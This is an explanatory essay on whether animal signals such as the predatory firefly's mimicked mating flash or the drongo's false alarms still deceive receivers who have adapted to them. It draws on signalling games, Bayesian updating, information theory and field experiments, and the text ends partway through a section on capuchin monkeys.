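# Whether receivers who discount signals at equilibrium are deceived

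## Signals, equilibrium and the firefly that imitates a mate

Deceptive signals mislead the receiver to the sender's advantage. Some birds give alarm calls when no predator is near, then eat the food the rest of the flock leaves behind. Some insects imitate the mating signals of the species they prey on. Philosophers of biology have tried to define what makes such signals deceptive, mostly with tools from game theory. They disagree about whether a signal still deceives receivers who have adapted to it, and their usual example is a firefly that imitates a mate. A population that keeps meeting a false signal tends to adjust until its members respond as well as anyone could who knew how often the signal was false but not when. Some philosophers hold that the signal then no longer deceives them, because their expectations are correct.

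### The predatory firefly

Many fireflies court by exchanging flashes. The male flashes his species' pattern as he flies, and a female perched in the vegetation answers with a flash after a characteristic delay. Carnivorous females of the genus *Photuris* answer males of another genus, *Photinus*, with the flash that a *Photinus* female would give, and try to seize and eat the males that come.

Naturalists had suspected for some time that some female fireflies prey on males of other species by imitating their mates, but nobody had seen it happen. In *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, Lloyd (1965) described walking at night with a pocket flashlight, imitating *Photinus* males to find their females. On five occasions, *Photuris* females answered instead. Lloyd watched one of them for half an hour at Gainesville, Florida. The local *Photinus* males gave two short pulses about two seconds apart,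 and their females answered about a second after the second pulse. The *Photuris* female gave the same answer to twelve passing males, and all twelve turned towards her at least part of the way. She dimmed her flashes as they drew near. The last male landed about 7 cm from her. After they had exchanged a few more flashes, Lloyd turned on the light and found her clasping him and chewing on the plate behind his head.

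According to *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, the predator gets both food and defensive chemicals called lucibufagins from her prey. *Photuris* cannot make these chemicals, which protect her and her eggs from their own predators.

El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt (2009), in *Firefly Femmes Fatales*, report a count from Lloyd's fieldwork. Lloyd followed 199 males of one *Photinus* species over 10.9 miles, while they gave 7,988 flash patterns. Two females of their own species answered, and so did eleven predatory *Photuris*. The sample of thirteen answers is small, but it shows that false signals need not be rarer than true ones. Most males that a predator answers escape, since El-Hani and colleagues put her capture rate at about 10–15% of attempts. They also describe *Photinus macdermotti* males that land some centimetres short of an answering light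 and then walk towards it slowly, flashing at longer and irregular intervals. They interpret this caution as an evolved response to the predator.

The philosophical discussion assumes a predator whose flash is a good copy of a mate's, but this has not been shown for every species that lures males with light. *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* reports field observations of females luring males with glows and flashes. The observers had not compared those flashes with the answers of *Photinus* females, so they left open whether this was mimicry.

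### The encounter as a game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the sender-receiver game in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts, and the result for each depends on both the act and the state. Lewis considered players who want the same outcome. Brian Skyrms (2008) kept the framework but replaced rational choice with evolution and simple learning in *Signals*, a draft of the book published under that title in 2010. The book has a chapter on deception, where the sender's and receiver's interests differ.

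Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, model the firefly encounter with four states: a *Photinus* ready to mate, a *Photinus* not interested, a *Photuris* ready to eat and a *Photuris* not interested. The essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* reduces these to three and assigns them simple probabilities. A male explores a patch of forest that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. (The ratio of mates to predators, two to one, is far higher than in Lloyd's count.) There are two signals, the mating flash and no flash, and two acts, approaching and staying away. The model omits the male's own opening flash.

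The game also needs payoffs, which for a firefly are average effects on survival and reproduction. The loss from approaching a predator therefore already accounts for the males that escape. The figures below are only illustrative.

| State | Sender's payoff if the male approaches | Male's payoff if he approaches | Payoff to each if he stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Predator | 3 | −9 | 0 |
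| Nothing | no sender | −2 | 0 |

A sender's strategy assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's strategy assigns an act to each signal. A strategy is a best response if, on average, it does at least as well as any alternative against the other side's strategy. Two strategies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

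In a forest without predators, females flash, empty patches stay dark, and males approach only flashes. This is a separating equilibrium, in which each state has its own signal, so the signal reveals the state. Now suppose there are also predators that can copy the flash. A predator gets 3 by flashing and 0 by staying dark, so all predators flash. Mates and predators are then pooling, which means that they send the same signal in different states. Out of 600 patches, 200 contain a mate and 100 a predator, so 300 produce a flash and two flashes in three come from mates. A male who approaches a flash gets on average 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 9 = 1, against 0 for staying away. He would lose 2 by approaching a dark patch. Mates, like predators, do better by flashing. Nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium that includes false signals.

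Pooling is partial when some senders in one of the pooled states send something else, for example if half the predators stayed dark because they had just fed. "Partial pooling" is also used more broadly for any equilibrium in which some states, but not all, are pooled. Pooling can arise without a conflict of interest. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, reports simulations of a game with three states, three signals and three acts in which sender and receiver want exactly the same thing. Just under 5% of the runs still ended with two states sharing a signal.

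The male's strategy in this equilibrium looks like the result of a calculation, but no firefly has to calculate. In the standard model of selection, the replicator dynamics, the share p(A) of a population that follows strategy A changes at the rate

p(A) × [U(A) − U],

where U(A) stands for what followers of A earn on average, and U for the average earnings of everyone in the population. Strategies that earn more than the average spread, and the others shrink. Say that half the males approach flashes, earning 1 per flash, and half ignore them, earning 0. The population average is 1/2, and the share of approachers grows at the rate 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4. It goes on growing until nearly all males approach. If predators became so common that fewer than three flashes in five came from mates, approaching would earn less than nothing and the same process would remove it.

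At Lloyd's ratio of two mates to eleven predators, males with the payoffs in the table should therefore ignore the flash, but real males still approach. The count alone is not enough to choose between two possible explanations. Approaching a real predator may reduce a male's payoff by much less than 9 on this scale. The reduction would have to be less than about 1.1 for approaching to be worthwhile at that ratio, which is not absurd given how many males escape and how hard it is to find a mate. Alternatively, real males may not have fully adjusted.

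Learning can take the place of selection. In the simplest model that Skyrms uses, an individual chooses each act with a probability proportional to the rewards that the act has brought so far. One can picture an urn for each signal, with balls of one colour for each act; a successful act adds a ball of its colour. For the simplest game with common interests there is a proof that this process leads to perfect signalling with probability one. A dead male learns nothing, of course, and El-Hani and colleagues attribute the fireflies' manoeuvres to natural selection and not to learning by individuals. Either way, as Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, observe, the receiver ends up responding as if he knew the sender's strategy. (This is Peter Lewis, not David.)

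### What the flash does to the probabilities

The probabilities of the states before the signal arrives are the prior, here 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The probabilities after it are the posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For the state "mate" it reads

P(mate | flash) = P(flash | mate) × P(mate) / P(flash).

The left side is the probability that a mate is there given that the male sees a flash. On the right, P(flash | mate) is the probability of a flash when a mate is there, and P(flash) is the overall probability of a flash, summed over all three states.

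When only mates flash, P(flash) is 1/3 and the posterior for a mate after a flash is (1 × 1/3) / (1/3) = 1. When every predator flashes too, P(flash) rises to 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The posterior is then (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3 for a mate, (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3 for a predator, and 0 for nothing.

Predators do not wait for males to adapt, so there is a period in which the mimic is already at work and the males still respond as if every flash came from a mate. The probabilities that fit their behaviour differ from those that fit the behaviour of their adapted descendants:

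| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After the flash, male not yet adapted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the flash, adapted male | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Counting gives the same result as the last row. Of the 300 flashes in 600 patches, 200 come from mates and 100 from predators. The results agree because the numerator in Bayes' rule is the share of all patches that have both a mate and a flash, and the denominator is the share that have a flash. The posterior at equilibrium is therefore the frequency of each state when the signal is sent. Probabilities that match real frequencies in this way are calibrated. A discounting receiver is one whose response is the best given how often senders use the signal in each state. The adapted male is such a receiver, and his probabilities are calibrated, since he puts a probability of 1/3 on a predator when he sees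 a flash and a third of the flashes come from predators.

He approaches all the same, because at these payoffs the gamble is worth taking. One time in three it goes badly for him.

### Skyrms's definition of deception

On the traditional philosophical account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. This definition fits fireflies poorly, because a *Photuris* female probably has no intentions about what a male believes, and it is doubtful that he believes anything. Skyrms wanted a theory that also covers bacteria, since they exchange signals too, and said that the sender-receiver framework accommodates signalling "where no plausible account of mental life is available". The article *deception as mimicry* therefore sorts the literature into accounts of human deception, which are hard to carry over to other organisms, and more general accounts such as Skyrms's.

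Fallis and Lewis give a reason for loosening the traditional account, and it applies to people too. Information often changes how likely a receiver thinks something is without producing an outright belief. A large bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the player has a strong hand, but it can raise enough doubt to make the opponent fold. If the hand is weak, the bet looks like deception.

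The definition in Skyrms's 2010 book, which Fallis and Lewis quote in full, replaces belief with probability and intention with benefit. It has three parts:

1. The signal moves probabilities in the wrong direction. Either it lowers the probability of the state in which the sender sends it, or it raises the probability of some other state.
2. Senders send it systematically.
3. It benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver.

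Requiring that deception be systematic and benefit the sender excludes accidents, as requiring intention did in the older account. A firefly that flashes the wrong pattern by accident may mislead a male, but nothing sustains the error. When a misleading signal benefits the sender, selection or learning will tend to preserve it.

Philosophers disagree somewhat about whether a signal must leave the receiver worse off to count as deceptive. Skyrms did not think this requirement mattered much. Fallis and Lewis would drop it, arguing that people sometimes deceive others to help them and that the receiver's loss does not explain why the signal persists. The requirement makes no difference in the firefly's case, because the male does lose. According to Fallis and Lewis, Skyrms measures gain and loss against what each side would have got had the receiver known the true state. A male who knew that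 a predator was there would stay away, and both would get 0. Instead, the predator gets 3 and the male gets −9.

The difficulty is in the first part of Skyrms's definition. When a predator flashes at a male who has not adapted, the probability he assigns to a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, and the probability he assigns to a mate rises from 1/3 to 1. Both changes are in the wrong direction, and even Fallis and Lewis, who deny that the flash deceives adapted males, agree that it was misleading when the mimicry began. An adapted male's probability for a mate still rises, from 1/3 to 2/3, which is enough by the letter of Skyrms's definition. But his probability for a predator, which is the true state, also rises, from 1/6 to 1/3, and over many flashes his expectations are exactly right. This leaves open whether the flash still deceives males who have adapted to it.

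## Stating the objection and finding what it proves

Fallis and Lewis answer that it does not. They accept Skyrms's general idea that to deceive a receiver is to mislead him to the sender's benefit, but they think his test for a misleading signal is wrong. Once they have corrected it, the predator's flash at equilibrium no longer counts as misleading. Their argument comes to four premises and a conclusion:

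1. A signal deceives a receiver only if it misleads him.
2. A signal misleads a receiver only if it makes his probabilities less accurate, which means that it moves them further from the truth.
3. At equilibrium, a predator's flash rules out the false state "nothing" and leaves the ratio between "mate" and "predator" as it was.
4. Ruling out a false state in this way does not make probabilities less accurate.
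5. So the flash does not mislead an adapted male, and therefore does not deceive him.

Fallis and Lewis's case for the firefly depends on how her flash affects the male's probabilities. It does not depend on the simpler claim that a predator cannot deceive a male who already allows for predators, which they do not believe. They assume throughout that the receiver responds as well as possible to the sender's strategy, but they remark that deception should be possible at the poker table even if the receiver knows what the sender is up to. They also describe an equilibrium, Signaling System 1.2, in which they think the sender does deceive. The broader claim that correct expectations protect a receiver from deception needs a separate argument.

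### The flash before and after adaptation

The premise about accuracy requires an inaccuracy measure, which is a rule that scores how far a set of probabilities lies from the true state. The simplest is the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability of the true state and gives a worse score the lower that probability is. By this rule, a signal misleads if and only if it lowers the probability of the state in which the sender sends it. Formal epistemologists have not agreed on which measure is correct, or on whether only one is, and Fallis and Lewis take no side.

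The choice of measure makes no difference when the mimicry begins, because a predator's flash then leaves the male certain that a mate is there, and his probabilities are as far from the truth as they can be.

For the adapted male, it helps to write Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of mate to predator after the flash = odds before × P(flash | mate) / P(flash | predator).

Mates are twice as common as predators, so the odds before the flash are 2 to 1. Every mate and every predator flashes, so the fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. The flash only rules out "nothing". The male had given that state a probability of 1/2, which now goes to the other two states in the same ratio, raising the probability of a mate to 2/3 and of a predator to 1/3.

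A predator is what is really there, and the male's probability for a predator has doubled. By the logarithmic rule his probabilities are more accurate than they were. (The Brier rule, which also considers how the remaining probability is spread over the false states, agrees here, though not in every case where a false state drops out.)

The premise about ratios holds in this equilibrium because all the predators flash, but it would fail in others. If half of them stayed dark, the fraction on the right would be 1 divided by 1/2, the odds after a flash would be 4 to 1, and the flash would favour "mate" over "predator". Males could adapt to that forest just as well, but the argument as it stands would not apply to them.

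### The shell game

The flash misleads even the adapted male by Skyrms's test, because it raises the probability of a false state, that the signaler is a mate. Fallis and Lewis reply with a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a player turn one over. The player has no idea where the ball is, so she gives each cup a probability of 1/3. She turns over the third cup and finds nothing, and her probabilities move to 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

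Suppose that the ball is under the second cup. The player's probability for the first cup, which is empty, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so she has been misled according to Skyrms's test. But she has only learned one place where the ball is not. Her probability for the first cup rose only because probabilities have to add up to 1, and her probability for the second cup rose by the same amount. The same thing happens whenever there are three or more states and a false one is ruled out.

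The test has stranger consequences too. Take three states, the first of which is true, and suppose evidence moves their probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). Skyrms's test counts this as misleading because the probability of the second state has gone up. Further evidence then moves the probabilities to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which also counts as misleading because the probability of the third state has gone up. Yet the test counts the two steps together as an improvement, since they raise the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower both false states from 1/3 to 1/4. Evidence that reversed the first step would also count as misleading, because it would lower the probability of the true state and raise that of the third.

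These examples seem decisive against the test as Skyrms wrote it, but he could have written a better one with a measure he already used. Fallis and Lewis point out that he used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Measured from certainty about the true state, this distance is equivalent to the logarithmic rule. If he had used this distance to define misleading signals, he would have kept the half of his test about the true state and dropped the half about the false ones.

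One might object that a shell game is a poor guide to deception because nobody sends the empty cup as a signal and nobody gains from what the player concludes. But the sender's benefit is a separate condition in the definition of deception, and a signal that makes the receiver's beliefs more accurate does so whether or not the sender benefits.

### Signaling System 1.1

The same shift in probabilities can come from a signal that serves its sender. Fallis and Lewis take a game from Skyrms's book and add a story about an imaginary species with three types of female: terrestrial, amphibious and purely aquatic. A male and a female can mate on dry land, in the water or on the beach. The female signals, and the male then chooses the place. In each cell, the first number is her payoff and the second is his.

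| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The three types are equally common, so the male starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. In Signaling System 1.1, terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. A male who receives the shared signal assigns a probability of 1/2 each to terrestrial and amphibious, and 0 to aquatic. Dry land and water would then each earn him 5 on average, while the beach earns him 8 with either type. He chooses the beach, which gives the female 10. If he receives the other signal, he infers that she is aquatic and takes her to the water. These strategies form an equilibrium.

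An amphibious female's signal meets every part of Skyrms's definition. It raises the male's probability for a false state, "terrestrial", from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. But his probabilities have moved exactly as the player's did when she found the third cup empty. It is as if the female had said that she is either terrestrial or amphibious, which is true. Fallis and Lewis conclude that she has withheld something without misleading him. The philosopher Birch (2019), who defines deception as strategic exploitation of the receiver, similarly objects that some other definitions count useful but ambiguous information as deceptive.

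This verdict on the amphibious female is easy to accept, much easier than the same verdict on the firefly. Terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal that suits them both, and neither type is imitating the other. Among the fireflies, mates used the flash first and predators copied it. But in both cases the signal rules out one false state and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so a test based only on how a signal changes probabilities must treat the two cases alike. Anyone who accepts the verdict for the amphibious female but rejects it for the firefly needs to identify some other difference between them.

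Skyrms seems to have been drawn to both verdicts. In passages that Fallis and Lewis quote, he allowed that one could read the predator's flash as "I am the kind who sends this signal", which would make it true, but added that it was "only a half-truth". Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, replied in a review of the book that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". A half-truth, in ordinary use, is a true statement that someone chooses because it will create a false impression, whereas a person who tells half the truth may simply leave out the rest. To call the flash a half-truth in this sense, one would have to show that it gives the male a false impression, which is the point in dispute.

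Fallis and Lewis are uncomfortable with their conclusion. They grant that the flash seems deceptive, call the predator sneaky, and describe the result as a bullet they have to bite. They consider two ways to avoid the conclusion.

One option is to say that a signal can mislead without making probabilities less accurate. They reject this because it would mean that the player in the shell game is misled when she learns that the third cup is empty. This is a good reason to reject Skyrms's test, but a weaker one against other ways of loosening the requirement, which might distinguish the firefly from the shell game by something other than probabilities.

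The other way is to say that a sender can deceive without misleading. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held, in a 1977 article on the intent to deceive, that preventing someone from becoming better informed can be enough. On that view the predator does deceive, since she keeps the male from finding out which kind of firefly is there. Fallis and Lewis reply that most philosophers would call this keeping someone in the dark, and reserve "deceive" for something more. That reply appeals to how philosophers use a word, and is a weaker argument than the shell game. *Deception as mimicry*, a more recent article, classifies the flash as deceptive because of its function, regardless of what each flash does to the male's probabilities. Fallis and Lewis did not hold to their own objection either. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they argue from a new account of signal content that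 mimicry does mislead and deceive.

### What correct expectations guarantee

The broader claim was that a signal cannot deceive receivers whose expectations are correct. A claim close to this is a theorem, and it holds at every equilibrium with calibrated receivers, whether or not the signal changes ratios.

Suppose that the state is s and the sender sends the signal m. The receiver's probability for the true state goes from P(s) to P(s | m), and one can score the change as

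gain = log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

The gain is positive if the probability of the true state rises and negative if it falls, so a negative gain means that the signal misled the receiver by the logarithmic rule. A doubling is a gain of one bit, and a halving is a loss of one bit. To find the average over all sendings, one weights each combination of state and signal by how often it occurs, P(s, m), and adds up:

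average gain = Σ P(s, m) × log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

Information theorists call this sum the mutual information of state and signal. It fits the approach of Skyrms, who measures a signal's information by how much the signal changes probabilities. Mutual information is never negative.

For each sending of a signal m, let x be the probability of the true state before the signal divided by its probability afterwards. The gain is minus the logarithm of x. The natural logarithm of any positive x is at most x − 1, so the average logarithm is at most the average of x, minus 1. Among the sendings of m, each state s comes up with frequency P(s | m), so the average of x is the sum of P(s | m) × P(s) / P(s | m), which is the sum of P(s) over the states in which senders ever use m. That sum is at most 1, so the average logarithm is at most 0 and the average gain is at least 0. Since this holds for each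 signal, it also holds for all of them together.

In the firefly's forest the calculation is easy, because darkness is a signal too:

| State and signal | Share of patches | Probability of the true state before | After | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate, flash | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Predator, flash | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Nothing, dark | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The adapted male gains one bit at every patch, so his average is one bit. In Signaling System 1.1, the male gains about 0.58 bits from a terrestrial or amphibious female and 1.58 bits from an aquatic one, for an average of about 0.92 bits.

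The theorem depends on calibration. The proof uses P(s | m) for both the probability that the receiver assigns to a state after the signal and the frequency of that state among the sendings. These numbers differ for a male who has not adapted. Suppose he still gives a predator only one chance in a thousand when he sees a flash. He gains about 1.58 bits from each mate's flash but loses about 7.4 bits from each predator's. Two-thirds of flashes come from mates, so he loses about 1.4 bits per flash on average, and his beliefs would be more accurate if he ignored flashes altogether.

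The objection therefore does prove something. Once the males are calibrated, nothing that predators do can make the flash mislead them on average. Predators could flash always, rarely or only when hungry, and as long as the males' probabilities kept up with the actual frequencies, the average flash would not move those probabilities away from the truth. (The Brier rule gives the same result.)

But this result is about averages, so it doesn't settle what happens in single sendings. A perfectly calibrated receiver may gain from most sendings of a signal and lose from a few, since a sum can be positive although some of its terms are negative. In the firefly's forest no term is negative because every predator flashes, so a flash raises the probability of a predator as much as that of a mate. Calibration alone would not guarantee this. In the equilibrium where Fallis and Lewis think the sender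 does deceive, a fully adjusted receiver gains on average although two of the terms are negative.

The theorem also bears on a dispute about Kant, who argued in the *Groundwork* that a maxim of lying whenever it was to one's advantage would defeat itself if everyone followed it. Other philosophers had already answered that universal deception involves no logical contradiction. Skyrms tried to go further and show that universal deception could be an equilibrium, using games in which every signal is deceptive. In his example, a variant of the game with the three types of female, each signal rules out one false state and so raises the probability of another.

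Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, objected that these signals leave the receiver less well informed than he could have been but do not mislead him, so Kant would not have regarded them as deception. Fallis did allow that Skyrms had shown universal deception to be possible in the sense of Chisholm and Feehan, who count keeping someone from knowing more as deception.

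That verdict applies only to Skyrms's example, but by the logarithmic rule no better example could succeed. If a signal lowered the probability of the true state every time it was sent, its average gain would be negative, which is impossible for a calibrated receiver. So at an equilibrium with calibrated receivers, no signal can mislead on every occasion, let alone every signal in a system. Something like Kant's claim is therefore true of misleading signals, though he was writing about the maxims of rational agents and had other reasons for it.

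### Inflated claims in economics

Economists have a similar thought about exaggeration. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a business executive who asked whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it. Kartik (2008) models such a world in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. A sender has a type, a number between 0 and 1, and wants the receiver to overestimate it. Each message has a fixed literal meaning of the form "my type is t". The sender may claim any type, but lying has a cost, and each further step from the truth adds more to that cost than the one before. The cost may come from the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying accounts or a plain dislike of lying.

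In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender claims to be a higher type than he is. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, and is therefore "not systematically deceived". Lying burdens the senders and does not raise their standing on average, but a sender who told the truth would be worse off, because the receiver would assume the usual exaggeration and underrate him. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, citing studies which found that they inflate their recommendations of a company when their brokerage firm has an underwriting relationship with it.

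Suppose, to simplify, that analysts rate shares from 0 to 10 and all add two points to their real estimate. Their clients know this and subtract two. A share that deserves a 5 gets a 7, and the client reads the 7 as a 5. The rating is false if taken literally, but the client ends up with exactly the right belief. An honest analyst who wrote 5 would leave the client thinking the share deserved a 3. Because Kartik fixes the literal meaning of each message in advance, he can speak of lies that deceive nobody. In the firefly model so far, the flash has no literal meaning, only an effect on the male's probabilities.

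The correction works less well at the top of the scale. Analysts cannot go above 10, so shares that deserve an 8, a 9 or a 10 all get a 10. In Kartik's full model, too, low types reveal themselves through their inflated claims, while high types pool on the highest messages. Some pooling remains however costly lying is, but only a little when the cost is high and a great deal when it is close to zero. If shares that deserve an 8, a 9 and a 10 are equally common, the client's best estimate for a share rated 10 is 9. That estimate is right on average, but a client who buys a share that deserves an 8 has still overrated it.

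## Finding out whether the receiver really discounts the signal

Fallis and Lewis's verdict on the firefly applies only to males who have adjusted to the predators, and so does the guarantee that a signal informs its receivers on average. A modeler can assume that the males have adjusted, but someone studying a real species has to find out, and watching how the animals respond to the signal may not be enough.

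### The response threshold

Let b be what a male gains by approaching a mate, and c what he loses by approaching a predator. If he stays away he gains and loses nothing. When he sees a flash, approaching pays if

P(mate) × b > P(predator) × c.

An adjusted male puts the probability of a mate at 2/3 and of a predator at 1/3, so he does better to approach as long as c is less than 2b. In the illustrative payoffs b is 6 and c is 9, so he approaches. A naive male takes every flash for a mate's, so his probabilities are 1 and 0, and he approaches whatever c is. Since both males approach, an observer who sees males flying towards predators can't tell whether they have allowed for the danger or know nothing about it.

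To separate them, one can change a quantity in the formula and see whether the behaviour changes too. The table keeps b at 6.

| Predators per 200 mates | Loss from a predator (c) | Naive male | Adjusted male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | approaches | approaches |
| 150 | 9 | approaches | stays away |
| 100 | 15 | approaches | stays away |
| 50 | 15 | approaches | approaches |

Changing the cost can also show how much a male doubts the flash. The two sides of the formula are equal at the point where he gives up, so his odds of a mate over a predator there are c/b. A calibrated male in this forest gives odds of 2 to 1 and stops approaching when c passes 12. A male who thinks that one flash in ten comes from a predator gives odds of 9 to 1 and keeps approaching until c passes 54. Both males doubt the flash, but only the first discounts it by the right amount. A change in behaviour is therefore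 evidence of some adjustment, but showing full adjustment would require estimates of b and c, which are hard to get for wild animals.

The test can also miss an adjustment that is really there. Males who learn from experience might respond to a change within a season. If selection has fixed the response, the same males will go on as before for the rest of their lives, and only their descendants will behave differently. An experiment lasting a few days could then find no change in a population perfectly adjusted to the conditions in which it evolved. For such species one would have to compare populations that have lived with different numbers of predators for a long time. (Whether a response tuned by selection amounts to an expectation is a separate question.)

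Skyrms and Barrett mention that the sex drive of male fireflies may be strong enough to make them "throw caution to the winds". Such males would approach at any realistic share of predators, whether or not they had adjusted, so the test would not work at all.

Sometimes a finer description of the behaviour helps. The model gives the male only two acts, but the cautious *Photinus macdermotti* males that El-Hani and colleagues describe have a third, the slow approach on foot, which gives rival males time to gather near the female. Suppose a slow approach gains 5 from a mate instead of 6, and loses 3 to a predator instead of 9. A naive male should fly straight in, since 6 is more than 5. An adjusted male gains 1 on average by flying straight in and 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 3, or about 2.3, by walking. With these payoffs, walking shows that he allows for predators, and an observer can see this without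 changing his surroundings. It doesn't show that he allows for the right number of them, because walking is better whenever more than one flash in seven comes from a predator.

### False alarms that cost a meal

Most of the field evidence concerns alarm calls. Here the receiver's act is to flee, and the expensive mistake is to ignore a true alarm. If L is the loss from ignoring a true alarm and m the cost of fleeing from a false one, fleeing pays when

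P(true) × L > P(false) × m.

The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of the Kalahari, follows meerkats and pied babblers while they look for food. It gives alarm calls when a predator approaches, but also when there is no predator and one of the animals has found something worth stealing. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* describes a 2011 study in which Tom Flower tracked 50 ringed drongos over eleven months. The drongos gave about three false alarms for every true one, and used false alarms in half of their thefts. Flower also played recorded calls to meerkats and babblers. They abandoned their food as readily for false alarms as for true ones, but not for other drongo calls.

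The recordings show that the meerkats and babblers cannot hear which alarms are false, but not that they are naive, since they might still allow for false alarms in general. At three false alarms to one true, fleeing is better if L is more than three times m, and L may be the animal's life while m is a meal. If a life is worth a hundred meals, fleeing is better as long as more than one alarm in 101 is true. Babblers that fully allowed for false alarms would then flee just as naive ones do. They also have other reasons to put up with the drongo, since with one on watch they can spend less time looking out for predators and more time feeding.

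A later experiment did find adjustment, partly because it measured how long the birds responded and not just whether they did. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, gave 22 babblers food and played them alarm calls in sets of three, with 20 minutes between calls and three days between sets. In some sets all three calls were the same type, either the drongo's own alarm or its imitation of a starling's. In others the third call was the other type. The babblers went back to feeding sooner after the third call than after the first if the type stayed the same, but took as long as they had at first if it changed.

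This adjustment was learned, and it took well under an hour. It is specific to the type of call, however, and drongos take advantage of that. One drongo may have as many as 32 types of alarm call. In the 151 cases where Flower and colleagues saw a drongo try again to rob the same target, it changed its call 74% of the time. Drongos changed calls more often after a failure, and those that changed were more likely to get the food than those that repeated the same call.

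A babbler can therefore be well adjusted to one of a drongo's false signals and poorly adjusted to another. Its undiminished response to the starling alarm may still be right, since real starlings also give that alarm and may be reliable. To find out, we would need to know what share of the starling alarms babblers hear comes from drongos.

### Repetition, falsehood and the caller's record

Animals often stop responding to a sound simply because they keep hearing it. Since every alarm in the babbler experiment was false, the birds may have been reacting to repetition and would have treated a true alarm the same way. Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019) ran an experiment on Western Australian magpies that separates the effect of repetition from the effect of false alarms, reported in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*.

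The experiment tested eight birds, each from a different group. Each bird heard the alarm call of one member of its group eight times, half a minute apart, while a rubber snake moved on a fishing line in front of it. It also heard another member's call eight times with the snake out of sight. Without the snake, the share of time the birds spent on the lookout fell from 59.4% after the first call to 9.1% after the last. With the snake, it went from 71.6% to 56.1%, which was not a significant decline.

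Seeing a snake is reason enough to stay alert, so a follow-up test matters more. Ten minutes later, Silvestri and colleagues played each call once more, this time without a snake. The magpies were more vigilant after the call that had come with a snake, although they never completely ignored the other. Repetition alone cannot explain this difference, so the birds had learned something about the calls. The test included no third call without a recent history, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from losing trust in one call and how much from gaining trust in the other. The experiment also used only one recording of each caller, so the birds may have remembered the recording rather than the caller. Silvestri and colleagues leave this question to further research.

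In playback experiments on vervet monkeys published in 1988, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth found a way to rule out mere boredom with a sound. Vervets have different alarms for leopards and eagles, and two calls for meeting a neighbouring group, a long trill called a "wrr" and a harsher "chutter". *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth 1996) recounts that a monkey who kept hearing another's wrr with no other group around stopped responding to it. She then responded just as weakly to the same caller's chutter, although it sounds quite different. But a monkey who had stopped responding to a companion's false leopard alarms still reacted strongly to that companion's eagle alarm.

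The philosopher Colin Allen, who helped to plan these experiments, adds that the vervets stopped responding only to calls from the same individual. They had thus learned to discount one caller on one subject. In *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys*, Allen (2013) also reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with meerkats, which gave no sign of discounting an unreliable caller's other alarms. Meerkats can probably tell each other apart, so this is unlikely to be the reason. In another experiment that Allen helped to design, they became more vigilant when one individual's voice came from two places within about four seconds, as if they had noticed that it could not have moved so fast. The failure to discount other alarms is what one would expect of a naive animal, but also of an adjusted one for which ignoring a true alarm would be very dangerous.

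Siberian jays distinguish between callers, though perhaps without keeping a record of each one. They warn their group about perched predators, and intruding neighbours sometimes give the same warning falsely to get at food. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) reports that breeding birds fled sooner and returned later when the warning played to them came from a former member of their group than when it came from a neighbour or a stranger. A stranger has never given the listener a false alarm, so the jays can't be relying only on each caller's past record. They seem to follow a more general rule of trusting birds they have lived with. A jay has to learn who these birds are, but the rule itself could come from learning or from selection.

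### Ignoring an alarm to keep the food

Capuchin monkeys provide the best example of how hard it can be to interpret a weaker response. Tufted capuchins in Argentina's Iguazú National Park give a call known as a hiccup when they notice a wild cat or a snake. *Monkeys crying wolf?* (Wheeler, 2009) describes 321 experiments with pieces of banana on platforms hung from trees. Observers followed one or two monkeys in each experiment, for 499 follows in total. Wheeler counted a burst of hiccups as deceptive only if there was no sign of a threat, no other monkey had called in the previous minute and the caller was not under attack.

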